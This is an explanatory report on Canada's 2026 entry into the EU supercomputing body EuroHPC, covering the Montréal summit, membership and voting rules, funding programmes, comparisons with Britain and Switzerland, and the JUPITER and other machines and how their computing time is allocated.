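# Canada's entry into the European supercomputer programme EuroHPC and the 2026 Canada-EU partnership

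## What Canada joined and what was agreed in Montréal

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is a European Union body that pools EU and national money to buy supercomputers and fund related research. On 30 October 2026 Canada became its 39th member country, or "participating state", and the first in the Americas. Canada joined at the 21st Canada-EU summit, a two-day meeting in Montréal. Prime Minister Mark Carney hosted António Costa, who chairs the meetings of the EU's national leaders as president of the European Council, and Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the EU's executive as president of the European Commission.

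According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026), Canada has joined EuroHPC, which will give Canadian researchers, innovators and businesses access to JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that ranks among the most powerful in the world. People in Canada will be able to apply for time on a shared pool of European supercomputers, and Canadian scientists will be able to work with European scientists on joint projects. A Canadian user sends a program and data over the internet to a computing centre in Europe and receives the results the same way.

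### Supercomputers, clouds and the shortage of both

A supercomputer is a large number of servers, called nodes, that are housed in one place and work together on one problem. In a weather forecast, for example, the program divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and gives each node a share of them. Each node calculates how wind, temperature and moisture change in its boxes over a short interval, sends the values at the edges to its neighbours, and moves on to the next interval once their values arrive. A slow network would leave thousands of expensive chips idle, so builders spend heavily on the links between nodes as well as on the nodes.

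A commercial cloud, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, also consists of servers in large buildings, but the company divides them among many customers with unrelated tasks. Anyone with a credit card can get a server within minutes, keep it for as long as they pay, and run a website on it day and night. Academic users of a public supercomputer usually pay nothing. They apply for time, reviewers judge the applications, and successful applicants receive a fixed amount of computing time, often measured in node-hours (one node for one hour). Their jobs then wait in a queue until enough nodes are free. The technical difference has shrunk, because cloud companies now rent out tightly linked clusters of AI chips that are effectively supercomputers, but cloud customers still get access by paying rather than by applying.

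AI has made both the chips and the fast networks hard to get. Like weather forecasting, training a large AI model uses thousands of chips that each work on part of the calculation and exchange results after every step. AI developers therefore want the same hardware as climate scientists and physicists, and the largest developers have far more money. *Canada forges deals with Europe in search for new AI allies* (Osman and Hemmadi, 2025) reported that in December 2025 the US Department of Energy was sponsoring two new supercomputers worth a combined US$1 billion, while OpenAI, Meta and other Silicon Valley companies were commissioning hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of AI infrastructure. Universities and startups cannot outbid buyers of that size, so their alternative is a machine that governments have paid for.

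### What EuroHPC is

The EU founded EuroHPC in the autumn of 2018 by a regulation of the Council, where the member states' ministers vote on laws. At the time, none of the world's ten fastest supercomputers stood in the EU, and European scientists and companies were increasingly using machines elsewhere. A top machine costs hundreds of millions of euros, which few member states would spend alone, so EuroHPC let them share the cost. A second regulation replaced the first in 2021, and an amendment in 2024 added AI factories, centres that combine AI-suited computing with support for companies and researchers. In December 2024, according to Osman and Hemmadi, the EU and seven of its member states together committed €1.5 billion to build or expand supercomputers.

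"Joint undertaking" is a term of EU law. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Union to set up such bodies to carry out its research and technology programmes. A joint undertaking is a legal person separate from the Commission, with its own budget, staff and governing board. It can sign contracts and own property, including supercomputers. EuroHPC's members include the EU, states and industry associations, so journalists often describe it as a public-private body. The separate legal form matters for Canada because a country can belong to a joint undertaking without belonging to the EU, if the founding regulation allows it.

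EuroHPC and the participating states jointly pay for the machines, and a computing centre, called the hosting entity, houses and operates each one. On the day Canada joined, the network included 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 AI factories, according to McLauchlan (2026) in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. According to a Politico report reprinted in Slashdot's *Canada to Join EU Network of Supercomputers* (2026), EuroHPC has a budget of €8.2 billion and will also run seven AI gigafactories, much larger computing centres that the EU wants built from 2027. Before Canada joined, the members were the 27 EU countries and eleven others, including Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Israel and Turkey.

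### The path to membership

EuroHPC's press release *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026) dates research cooperation with Canada to the 1996 Agreement for Scientific and Technological Cooperation. For most of the next three decades, supercomputers played little part in the relationship. Canada and the EU launched a Digital Partnership at their November 2023 summit. The Government of Canada's *Canada and EU boost their strategic digital partnership to address new challenges* (2024) lists its priorities as AI, quantum science, semiconductors, online platforms, secure international connections and cyber security. In 2024 Canada also became associated to part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, which supplies some of EuroHPC's money.

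The next summit, in Brussels on 23 June 2025, dealt mainly with defence. Its two main results were a Security and Defence Partnership and a broader "Strategic Partnership of the Future" (Government of Canada, *Joint declaration following the fourth Canada-European Union Joint Ministerial Committee Meeting*, 2025). The leaders also decided to work towards a digital trade agreement.

The Digital Partnership Council, the ministerial meeting that steers the Digital Partnership, first met in Montréal on 8 December 2025. Its chairs were Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of AI and digital innovation, and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. They signed a memorandum on AI and another on digital credentials. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), in *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*, credited the meeting with "concrete deliverables" on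 AI factories and supercomputers, among other things. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) is less concrete. In it, the two sides "intend to" collaborate on "the deployment, access and use" of large AI infrastructures, both European and Canadian, and to look for stronger cooperation on high-performance computing through Horizon Europe. The statement gives no dates or sums for any of this and does not mention EuroHPC by name.

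Virkkunen was more direct in an interview the same week, telling Osman and Hemmadi that the EU would like Canada to be the first "offshore" country to join EuroHPC. Israel and Iceland were already members, so she presumably meant a country across an ocean. Her remark is the earliest public statement of the aim in this sequence, and Canada joined less than eleven months later.

In September 2026 the political relationship moved faster than the technical one. Smith's *Digital trade and critical minerals emerge as key pieces* (2026) reports that von der Leyen surprised officials on both sides by announcing that she wanted Canada to become the EU's first associate member, a status nobody had defined. On 17 September Carney addressed the European Parliament in Strasbourg. Global News' *Read a transcript of Carney’s speech to the European Parliament* (2026) summarises the speech as a pitch for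 cooperation in AI, critical minerals and defence. On the eve of the summit EU officials told Smith that they wanted Canada to participate more fully in EU programmes, as it had by joining Security Action for Europe, the EU's €150 billion fund for military procurement. EuroHPC fits this approach well, because Canada joins existing EU programmes one at a time and each entry needs far less negotiation than a new institution would.

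The summit opened on Thursday 29 October. That day Canada announced it was taking a stake in Cohere, a Toronto AI company that is in effect acquiring its German counterpart Aleph Alpha. Politico broke the news about EuroHPC the same day, and the formal announcements followed on Friday.

EuroHPC membership was one item in a larger package, the Alliance for the Future. The leaders launched it in a joint statement, the European Council's *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future* (2026), which aims to create "a common prosperity and economic security space". The alliance is a political programme, and each part needs its own agreement before it takes effect. The Canadian side counted more than twenty new measures, including a competition agreement and the end of negotiations on a Digital Trade Agreement, and listed further subjects on which talks are only beginning.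 The programme also covers defence, energy, the Arctic and support for Ukraine, and other like-minded countries can join parts of it. The two sides intend to define what associate membership would mean by the 2027 summit. In *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (2026), Scott counts only three technology announcements that had got beyond the proposal stage: the digital trade negotiations, the competition pact and EuroHPC.

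### The reasons each side gave

Canada's official case begins with sovereignty. The Prime Minister of Canada said on the day that a country's ability to live as it chooses now requires secure access to AI, semiconductors, payment systems and several other things. Carney had made this argument more starkly in Strasbourg. In *Prime Minister Carney delivers an address to the European Parliament*, Carney (2026) told the members that economic integration "is now being weaponised" and that technology platforms "increasingly seek to act as sovereign powers". Yet the government listed EuroHPC among its measures to create opportunities for students, researchers and entrepreneurs, and there it cited the modest, practical benefits of closer collaboration on AI and faster discovery. Solomon argued from scale, saying at the announcement that membership means "access to a compute power no one can build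 alone".

The EU's stated goal is "strategic autonomy", the capacity to act without depending on outsiders, and EuroHPC JU expects Canada's entry to support that goal in supercomputing, AI and quantum computing. Virkkunen had explained the reasoning for working with partners in December 2025: the EU does not want to depend on any one country for critical technologies and is building up its own capacity, "but we also see that we can't be competitive alone". According to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026), von der Leyen described the arrangement as an exchange in which Canadian industry, startups and research organisations can use European machines, and the EU can draw on Canada's technology industry to enlarge a shared AI ecosystem. Canada is also planning a public AI supercomputer, and Solomon told McLauchlan that Canada would be open to making it part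 of the European network.

In the joint statement, the leaders say more diplomatically that geopolitical tensions, economic fragmentation and competition for strategic technologies are changing the world, and that Canada and the EU will therefore reduce their "shared vulnerabilities". They promise to work together on digital infrastructure "facing unprecedented demand", including "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure".

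Much of this is obviously about the United States. In the joint statement the leaders "deeply regret" American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, so Scott was not quite right to say that neither side referred to the United States explicitly. The leaders were more careful about technology, as the ministers in Montréal had been in December, when they avoided criticising American AI policy by name. People outside government spoke more freely. Osman and Hemmadi contrasted the December agreements with the White House's declared aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank on economic sovereignty, told them that American trade and industrial policy was "really spurring" the new coordination. The timing and the official vocabulary of trust and sovereignty support Bednar's reading. But Canada and Europe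 would want more computing power even without a quarrel with Washington, because their researchers were already short of it.

### What "access" means

The official texts of 30 October all treat Canada as a EuroHPC member. They differ on what a Canadian gets out of it.

Of the three descriptions of Canada's access, EuroHPC's covers the most machines and makes the most cautious promise. Canada, "along with" the other participating states, "will be able to access" the supercomputing, AI and quantum resources that EuroHPC provides. The promise is to the country as a whole, on the same footing as the other participants. The Canadian government promises more but names fewer machines. Its heading is "Give Canadian scientists access to some of the world's most powerful supercomputers", but the text below, which also includes businesses, mentions only JUPITER. The joint statement, as summarised in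 The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* (2026), is the vaguest. It says that the EU is welcoming Canada into EuroHPC and that the two sides will strengthen their cooperation on advanced computing and AI infrastructure. This commitment is between governments and does not specify who may use which machine.

The journalist McLauchlan, citing the government, gave the most exact account: researchers and businesses in Canada "will be able to apply to access JUPITER". EuroHPC awards computing time mainly through access calls, which are published invitations to apply, and applications can fail. The prime minister's office wrote that membership will "give" Canadians access to JUPITER, which is best read as meaning that they can apply for time, with no guarantee of getting it. The item on supercomputers in the office's release includes no number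 of node-hours, no share reserved for Canada and no starting date.

TechSpot reported that von der Leyen spoke of "privileged access" for Canadian industry. Canadian companies do have an advantage over companies in countries outside EuroHPC, which may not be allowed to apply at all. But EuroHPC has announced no advantage for them over companies in member countries such as Finland or Portugal, with which they may compete for the same supercomputer hours.

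## How a country outside the EU joins EuroHPC, pays and votes

To join EuroHPC, a country outside the EU must be linked to one of two EU funding programmes, be willing to pay, and have the approval of the existing members. It does not need an accession treaty. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* governs EuroHPC and contains its statutes in an annex. The latest amendment, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, took effect in January 2026 and added gigafactories, a quantum technology programme and more money.

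### Who may apply and who decides

The 2021 statutes list the 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway as members. They also reserve places for Montenegro, North Macedonia, Switzerland and Turkey, provided each is associated to at least one of the EU programmes that finance EuroHPC. An associated country pays into a programme's budget under an agreement with the EU, and its researchers can then compete for the programme's money on much the same terms as researchers in the EU. Any other non-EU country, anywhere in the world, may apply if it is associated to Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme and contributes to EuroHPC's finances.

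Canada qualified through its association with Horizon Europe. The agreement, signed in Montréal on 3 July 2024, covers only Pillar II, which funds collaborative research. The European Commission's *Canada joins Horizon Europe programme* (2024) puts that pillar's budget at €52.4 billion of the programme's €93.5 billion. The statutes do not distinguish between association with the whole programme and with one pillar, and Canada's admission shows that one pillar is enough. Times Higher Education's *Horizon Europe* (2026) reported that Japan joined Pillar II in July 2026, following South Korea into the programme, so both now meet the condition that Canada met.

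A country applies to the Governing Board, on which the Commission, representing the EU, and the participating states have one representative each. The applicant must accept the statutes and EuroHPC's other rules in writing, give its reasons for joining, and explain how its national supercomputing strategy fits EuroHPC's objectives. Since January 2026, the applicant can use a quantum technology strategy instead. The board considers what the country would add to EuroHPC and may ask for clarifications.

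Admission requires the votes of the Commission and at least half the participating states. There were 38 participating states before Canada joined, so 19 had to agree. Absent members count in the total, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Only the Commission can block an applicant on its own. National parliaments in the EU do not have to ratify the admission, which helps explain why Canada joined so soon after Virkkunen's remark.

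By accepting the statutes, Canada also accepted that EuroHPC's supercomputers must be located in EU member states, so it cannot host one. Canada's planned public AI supercomputer could still join the European network, as Solomon suggested it might, because EuroHPC can help connect machines that participating states make available voluntarily. But Canada would have to negotiate the terms, because the "seal" that the Council created in January 2026 for national machines joining the network is only for EU member states.

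### What Canada's association opens and what stays closed

EuroHPC spends money from three EU programmes. Organisations from a member country outside the EU can take part in a project only if their country is associated to a programme related to that project. Under the Council of the European Union's 2021 scheme, Horizon Europe pays for new computing technology, scientific and industrial applications, and international cooperation. The Digital Europe Programme pays for machines, training and wider use, and part of the work of joining the machines into one service. The Connecting Europe Facility, a fund for transport, energy and digital networks, pays for the high-speed links.

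Canada does not appear to be associated with the Digital Europe Programme. The European Commission's overview of research relations, *Canada*, covers Pillar II and the 1996 science agreement but does not mention Digital Europe. EuroHPC JU's account of Canada's research ties with the EU also mentions only the 1996 agreement and Horizon Europe. These omissions do not prove that Canada has no association to Digital Europe, but such an association would have been directly relevant to EuroHPC's announcement.

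Under these terms, a Canadian university can join a European consortium that designs low-power processors, develops new algorithms or adapts a climate model to an exascale machine. It could not expect Digital Europe money for a training programme or for a national competence centre, an office that helps companies and public bodies start using supercomputers. Canada could set up such a centre at its own expense.

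The boundary between the programmes became less sharp in January 2026, when the Council deleted the three paragraphs that had tied each programme's money to particular kinds of work. The conditions of each research call now matter more than the general scheme. Some calls may be closed to Canadians even within Horizon Europe, because Article 22(5) of its regulation lets the EU restrict participation in sensitive fields, which have included AI and quantum technology. Britain and Switzerland each had to wait for access to sensitive calls after their association began.

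The 2021 regulation opens the EU's share of time on machines bought after 2020, including JUPITER, to users in any country associated to Horizon Europe or Digital Europe, even if the country is not a member of EuroHPC. Canada met that condition in 2024. On the wording of the law, Canadians therefore already qualified for time on these machines, the benefit that the government put at the top of its announcement of 30 October, subject to the access rules that the Governing Board sets. For machines bought under the original 2018 regulation, the country must have been associated to Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe, and Canada never was. The board can make exceptions for users from any country where it finds that justified.

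Membership matters more for research projects and for decisions. Before 30 October, Canada could at most have sent a non-voting observer to the board. Membership may also matter for the gigafactories. The EU's share of time on them will be open to users in associated countries, as with the supercomputers, but companies from outside EuroHPC may be restricted or excluded from the consortia that build the gigafactories. The rules expressly admit companies established in participating states, among others. A Canadian company still could not lead a consortium from Canada, because the coordinator must have its headquarters in the EU and be under EU control.

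### Who pays for what

The €8.2 billion budget that Politico reported is almost certainly the EU's maximum contribution, doubled. In January 2026, the Council of the European Union raised that maximum to €4.12 billion, on condition that the participating states at least match it. Equal contributions of €4.12 billion would total €8.24 billion, but EuroHPC does not hold that sum.

| EU programme | Maximum set in 2021 | Maximum set in 2026 | Is Canada associated? |
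|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | €900 million | €1,660 million | Yes, to Pillar II |
| Digital Europe Programme | €1,981.3 million | €2,142.3 million | Apparently not |
| Connecting Europe Facility | €200 million | €320 million | Apparently not |
| Total | €3,081.3 million | €4,122.3 million | |

About 60% of the EU's money thus comes from programmes to which Canada seems to have no link. Most of the January increase went to the Horizon Europe part, which grew from 29% of the total to 40%, so Canada joined at a better time than a year earlier. The €8.2 billion also excludes private money. The industry associations that belong to EuroHPC must bring in at least €900 million.

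Participating states pay no fixed membership fee. The EU covers EuroHPC's administrative costs, up to €92 million, and the states arrange among themselves how to deliver their half of the rest. In practice, they contribute in two main ways.

The expensive way to take part is to help buy and run a supercomputer. The EU pays up to half the cost of the largest machines and up to 35% for mid-range ones, and the host country or a group of countries pays the rest. If the hosting entity pays some of the running costs itself, those count as an in-kind contribution from its country, even though the money doesn't pass through EuroHPC. A non-EU state can join such a group, but the hosting entity needs the Commission's agreement before it invites further states. In return, the state gets part of the machine time left after the EU takes its share. This is the obvious route for Canada if it wants guaranteed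 machine time instead of just the right to apply for it.

The cheaper way is to top up research grants. When an organisation takes part in a EuroHPC research project, EuroHPC reimburses part of its costs, and its own government is expected to pay at least as much again. If a Canadian university had eligible costs of €1 million and EuroHPC reimbursed half, Canada would pay the other €500,000. Each state gives EuroHPC an estimate of these payments every year, before the board adopts the annual work programme. A state can veto the use of its own money for its own applicants on grounds of national strategy, so a Canadian team could do well in the European evaluation and still not get the Canadian half. Early-stage quantum research is an exception, since the EU now has to fund part of it at 100%.

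It is unclear how much Canada will pay. The Prime Minister of Canada's release lists no sum for the item on supercomputers. Canada has also contributed indirectly since 2024 by paying into the Horizon Europe budget, but the European Commission gave no amount when it announced Canada's association with that programme. Because Canada hosts no machine, its direct contribution could be small and depend on how many Canadian teams win grants. The best evidence will come from EuroHPC's annual activity reports, which must show the grants awarded and machine time used for each country.

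A member that fails to pay its committed contributions loses its vote until it pays, and the board can expel it. A member can also leave with six months' notice. Either way, its liability for EuroHPC's debts is limited to its own contributions, so the financial risk to Canada is modest.

### How the votes are weighted

The Governing Board tries to reach consensus and votes only when it cannot. The Commission always holds half the votes, and the subject of the vote determines who shares the other half.

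| Decision | Who votes alongside the Commission | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting members, appointing the director, setting access rules for the EU's share of machine time | All 39 states, equally | The Commission and at least half the states |
| Planning purchases and choosing where machines will stand | The 27 EU states | The Commission and a qualified majority |
| Tenders for a particular machine, and its later transfer or sale | The states that pay for it, in proportion to their contributions | 75% of all votes |
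| Research, training and network programmes | All 39 states equally, then the 27 EU states alone | The Commission and 55% of the states, then the Commission and a qualified majority |

A qualified majority is at least 55% of EU states (15 of the 27) that together have at least 65% of the EU's population.

Iceland, a EuroHPC member outside the EU with fewer than half a million people, has the same voting power as Germany. The 39 member states split half of the board's votes equally, so each holds about 1.28% of the total. If the board voted on stricter access rules for the EU's share of machine time, for example, the support of the Commission and 19 states would not be enough, because 19 is just under half of 39. The rules would pass if Iceland joined them. If the Commission voted against the rules, all 39 states together could not adopt them.

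Iceland has less influence over the annual research programme. At least 22 states must agree in the first vote. Iceland, the eleven other non-EU members and ten EU states could reach that number with the Commission's support. The EU states would then vote again on their own, and the programme would fail because fifteen of them must agree. Non-EU members can block a programme more easily than they can pass one. If all twelve and six EU states oppose it, only 21 states are left in favour and the proposal fails in the first vote.

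Iceland has no vote when the board chooses a site for a new supercomputer. Once the site is chosen, Iceland can gain votes on that machine's tenders by helping to pay for it. The states hold half of those votes, divided according to what each contributes, so if Iceland covers 2% of what the states pay, it has 1% of the total vote.

Canada is in the same position. The board counts population only among EU states, so Canada's population of more than 40 million does not affect its vote. That vote has full weight on the rules for using the machines but much less on which machines Europe buys. Only the EU states and the Commission decide on gigafactory sites and on access to the EU's share of computing time there. It is not entirely clear whether Canada can vote on training and other work that Digital Europe funds. The article on voting gives every participating state a vote in the opening ballot,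 but the preamble to the 2021 regulation links non-EU states' voting rights to the programmes they have joined.

### How the United Kingdom and Switzerland fared

The United Kingdom is the closer precedent for Canada, because it too came in through Horizon Europe. According to UKRO (2025), the UK Research Office, which advises universities on European funding, Britain's association to Horizon Europe began on 1 January 2024. The UK government announced its entry into EuroHPC on 13 May that year and promised "enhanced access to future supercomputer research funding". This meant the part of the funding that comes from Horizon Europe, which UKRO's *UK Joins the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* valued at £770 million for 2021 to 2027. That is roughly €900 million, the whole of Horizon Europe's contribution under the 2021 rules, so researchers from every member compete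 for it and none of it was set aside for Britain. Any similar figure given for Canada is best read as a shared total too.

Britain also had to match the grants with its own funds "on a case-by-case basis", according to the technology news site UKTN (2024). The UK government later said that researchers had free access to the machines "via the UK's association to Horizon Europe", which agrees with the wording of the regulation.

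Some opportunities opened to Britain only later. UKRO's *UK researchers access more quantum and space Horizon funding* put its initial access at more than 95% of Horizon Europe's calls, and further quantum and space calls opened to it under the 2025 work programme. The UK government also invited public research organisations to bid to host an AI Factory Antenna, a national centre linked to an AI factory in another country. An antenna would suit Canada too, because it would give local users a point of contact without requiring a EuroHPC machine in Canada.

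The Council reserved a place in EuroHPC for Switzerland in 2021, but Switzerland could not take it up without being associated with the EU programmes. In July 2024 the European Commission was still negotiating with Switzerland. The country had earlier helped pay for LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. The statutes let former members in this position keep voting, but only on the machines they had paid for.

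Switzerland then gained wider access than the UK had. On 10 November 2025, it signed an agreement that associated it to both Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme, backdated to the start of that year, according to *Status update* (2025) from SERI, the Swiss state secretariat for research. A month later, after a validation process at the Commission, SERI announced full Swiss access to restricted calls in strategic fields, including AI and quantum technology. Switzerland was a participating state in EuroHPC by the time Canada joined. Because Switzerland is associated to both programmes, its organisations can now compete for a wider range of EuroHPC grants than Canada's can.

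Both countries improved their position through agreements on the wider EU programmes, which EuroHPC's board does not control. If Canada wants access to the training funds or the restricted calls, it will have to negotiate with the Commission.

### What happens after 2027

Canada joined late in EuroHPC's funding cycle. Horizon Europe and Digital Europe both end in 2027, and EuroHPC must launch its last calls for research proposals and tenders under the current rules by 31 December 2027, fourteen months after Canada's entry. In justified cases, it can use leftover money for calls until the end of 2028. Writing a proposal with European partners takes months, so Canadian teams may have only one or two realistic chances at each type of grant before the current funding runs out.

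EuroHPC itself lasts longer. The Council of the European Union's regulation keeps it in existence until 31 December 2033 so that it can see its research projects through and go on operating its machines. No clause ends Canada's membership in 2027, but the rules on who may use the machines and who may receive grants refer to Horizon Europe by name. Once that programme ends, Canada's seat on the board could be worth much less unless Canada is associated to the successor programme and the Council amends the regulation to match.

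When the EU changed programmes in 2021, the Council replaced EuroHPC's founding regulation, tied new machines to the new programmes, and left older machines open to users in countries that had been associated to Horizon 2020. Switzerland had no new association and lost its place in EuroHPC. If the EU did the same at the next change of programmes, Canadians might remain eligible for time on today's machines but lose access to new ones and to new research grants. They would then have fewer machines to use as the current ones wear out.

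The Montréal package's plan for Horizon Europe therefore matters for EuroHPC too. The Prime Minister of Canada announced that Canada and the EU "will launch negotiations to join the next Horizon Europe" over the coming months. The government presented the plan as research collaboration and did not link it to supercomputers. If Canadian negotiators want EuroHPC membership to keep its value, they need to secure an association that covers the parts of the next Horizon Europe that finance computing, as well as a link to whatever replaces Digital Europe.

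The timetable is tight but workable. Last time, the two sides finished negotiating in November 2023 and signed in July 2024. In the meantime, the European Commission let Canadian organisations apply for the 2024 Pillar II calls as prospective beneficiaries. It could offer a similar arrangement to cover a gap at the start of 2028, provided the talks are far enough along by then.

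## The supercomputers and how their time is divided

McLauchlan reported 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 AI factories. These categories overlap, and the count almost certainly includes machines that nobody can use yet.

EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* lists only twelve supercomputers. Eleven are running, although DAEDALUS in Greece was not yet fully open to European users in June 2026. The twelfth, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027. It is unclear which two machines make up the difference. One may be LISA, an upgrade to the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, which first entered the world rankings in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The other may be a machine ordered for an AI factory.

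The quantum computers are at an earlier stage. EuroHPC JU inaugurated the first, PIAST-Q, in Poznań, Poland, and was still installing others in 2026. It is connecting them to its supercomputers so researchers can test whether a quantum processor helps with part of a problem, for instance in chemistry.

The AI factories are built around supercomputers, so the same machine can appear in the counts of both supercomputers and AI factories. When the EU created the AI factory category, EuroHPC JU (2024) listed the intended users as startups, small and medium-sized companies, larger industry, universities and the public sector. The network also includes thirteen AI Factory Antennas.

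### JUPITER

The Jülich Supercomputing Centre operates JUPITER on the campus of the Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large research centre in western Germany. JUPITER has two parts, the Booster and the Cluster. The Booster, which provides the speed JUPITER is known for, runs on Nvidia's GH200 "superchips". Each combines a general-purpose processor (CPU) with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used to train most AI models. The Cluster is for programs that make poor use of GPUs, and its processor, Rhea1, comes from the European company SiPearl.

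EuroHPC puts the number of superchips at about 24,000. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*, the machine's entry in the twice-yearly ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, lists 4,801,344 cores, which allows a more exact count. TOP500 counts 204 cores per GH200 superchip, made up of 72 CPU cores and 132 processing blocks in the GPU. The Booster therefore has 23,536 superchips. Jülich puts four in each node, which makes 5,884 nodes.

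In TOP500's test, the Booster reached 1,000 petaflops, or 10^18 calculations a second, which is the threshold for exascale. Its theoretical maximum is 1,226 petaflops. It drew 15.8 megawatts during the test, and Jülich plans to use the waste heat to warm campus buildings.

JUPITER entered the TOP500 ranking in fourth place in June 2025, at 793 petaflops, and was still fourth in November 2025, when it ran at full speed. It fell to fifth in June 2026, when the Chinese machine LineShine entered in first place. JUPITER was still fifth in November 2026, as the top ten had not changed since June (TOP500, 2026).

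The other four machines with exascale scores are LineShine, at 2,198 petaflops, and three in the United States: El Capitan (1,809), Frontier (1,353) and Aurora (1,012). The figures in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) also show that JUPITER performs more calculations per watt than any of them. Aurora is only about 1% faster than JUPITER but draws nearly two and a half times as much power.

### The other machines and Alice Recoque

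The next five machines are much smaller. The speeds in the table come from EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026), and the chips and ranks come from EuroHPC JU's current machine list.

| Machine | Location | Main AI chips | Measured speed, June 2026 (petaflops) | TOP500 rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | Kajaani, Finland | AMD Instinct | 379.7 | 11 |
| Leonardo | Bologna, Italy | 13,824 Nvidia Ampere | 241.2 | 13 |
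| MareNostrum 5 (GPU part) | Barcelona, Spain | Nvidia Hopper | 175.3 | 18 |
| DAEDALUS | Lavrio, Greece | Nvidia GH200 | 85.7 | 34 |
| Arrhenius | Linköping, Sweden | 1,528 Nvidia GH200 | 66.8 | 45 |

MareNostrum 5 also has a large CPU part, which ranks 68th on its own. The remaining five machines are MeluXina in Luxembourg, Karolina in Czechia, Discoverer in Bulgaria, Deucalion in Portugal and Vega in Slovenia. Their best rankings range from 190th to 389th. JUPITER accounts for about half of the group's measured speed, which explains why the Canadian government mentioned no other machine.

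Another reason is that Canadians qualify by right only for machines bought after 2020, and eight of the eleven running machines go back to plans made under the 2018 regulation. ENCCS (2021), Sweden's national competence centre for supercomputing, counted three large and five small machines in a presentation in April 2021, before the second regulation existed. Canada's entitlement is therefore clearest for JUPITER, DAEDALUS and Arrhenius. The Governing Board can admit Canadians to the others, and EuroHPC's broad promise of access on 30 October suggests that it intends to, but applicants should check the eligibility rules in each access call.

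Alice Recoque, named after a French computer pioneer, will be Europe's second exascale machine and will also be open to Canadians under the post-2020 rule. It will stand at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. France leads the group that will operate it, with the Netherlands and Greece as partners. Each node in the main part will have one 256-core AMD processor and four AMD MI430X GPUs, each with 432 gigabytes of fast memory. Large memory is useful for AI because a model too big for one chip has to be split across several, and exchanging data between them takes time.

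EuroHPC describes Alice Recoque as an exascale system and the supercomputer of "AI Factory France". Its expected speed is about one exaflop, the same as JUPITER's, but this figure is a poor guide to how the two will compare on AI work.

### Why a TOP500 rank says little about AI training

TOP500 ranks machines by a test called High Performance Linpack, in which the machine solves a set of linear equations. For its official score, JUPITER solved about 22.5 million equations with as many unknowns. Solving n equations this way takes roughly (2/3)n³ calculations, or about 7.6 × 10^21 in this case. At 10^18 calculations a second, that takes a little over two hours.

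The test requires high precision. Heise online's *Forschungszentrum Jülich celebrates Europe's first Exaflops Supercomputer* specifies that JUPITER's score refers to FP64 arithmetic, which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits. Climate models and many physics simulations need this precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. It repeatedly adjusts billions of parameters by small amounts, and later steps correct most of the rounding errors. Low-precision calculations need less circuitry and move less data, so a chip can do many more of them per second.

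The main TOP500 list does not necessarily rank machines in the right order for AI, because some chips speed up much more than others at low precision. TOP500 also publishes results for HPL-MxP, a version of the test run mostly at lower precision. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* gives El Capitan's HPL-MxP score as 16.7 exaflops, about nine times its standard score. LineShine, which has no GPUs, scored 7.92 exaflops, only 3.6 times its standard score. LineShine ranked first on the main list but fourth on the mixed-precision list, with less than half of El Capitan's result.

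Operators often advertise a separate "AI" speed, which can overstate how fast a machine runs in practice. EuroHPC credits Leonardo with up to 10 exaflops at 16-bit precision, about forty times its TOP500 score. Real training runs don't reach this theoretical maximum because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other nodes.

Most applicants will use only a small part of a machine, so its rank hardly matters to them. The type of chip and the number of hours awarded matter much more. A team with 100 superchips on Arrhenius, which ranks 45th, should train a model about as fast as a team with 100 on JUPITER, because both machines use the GH200.

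### Who owns the hours

EuroHPC owns its largest supercomputers and shares ownership of the mid-range ones with the host country. Under the 2021 EuroHPC regulation, the EU's share of the time on either type of machine is proportional to its share of the cost of buying and running it. If the EU pays 40% of the lifetime cost of a large machine, it gets 40% of the time.

The limits on EU funding therefore also cap the EU's share of computing time, at 50% on the largest machines and quantum computers and 35% on mid-range ones. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* gives the same range, 35% to 50%, for the share of capacity that EuroHPC JU manages. The 2024 amendment on AI factories raised the limit on EU funding for AI supercomputers to 50% of purchase and running costs, as Agence Europe's *EU Council validates position on use of supercomputers for development of AI* reported.

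The remaining time belongs to the host country, or to the group of countries that paid for the machine, which divide it among themselves as they choose. Germany can therefore use at least half of JUPITER for its own researchers under its own rules. Canada has not paid towards any of the machines, so Canadians can compete only for the EU's share.

Five years after a large machine passes its acceptance test, EuroHPC's Governing Board may transfer it to the host or sell it, which would presumably end EuroHPC's control over the EU's share of the computing hours.

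Public-sector users get time from the EU's share for free, as do companies doing research funded by Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme and, where appropriate, small and medium-sized companies working on their own innovations. All but the last group must share the resulting knowledge openly. Firms pay market prices for ordinary commercial use, which is limited to 20% of the EU's share, or 10% of the total hours on a machine where the EU holds half.

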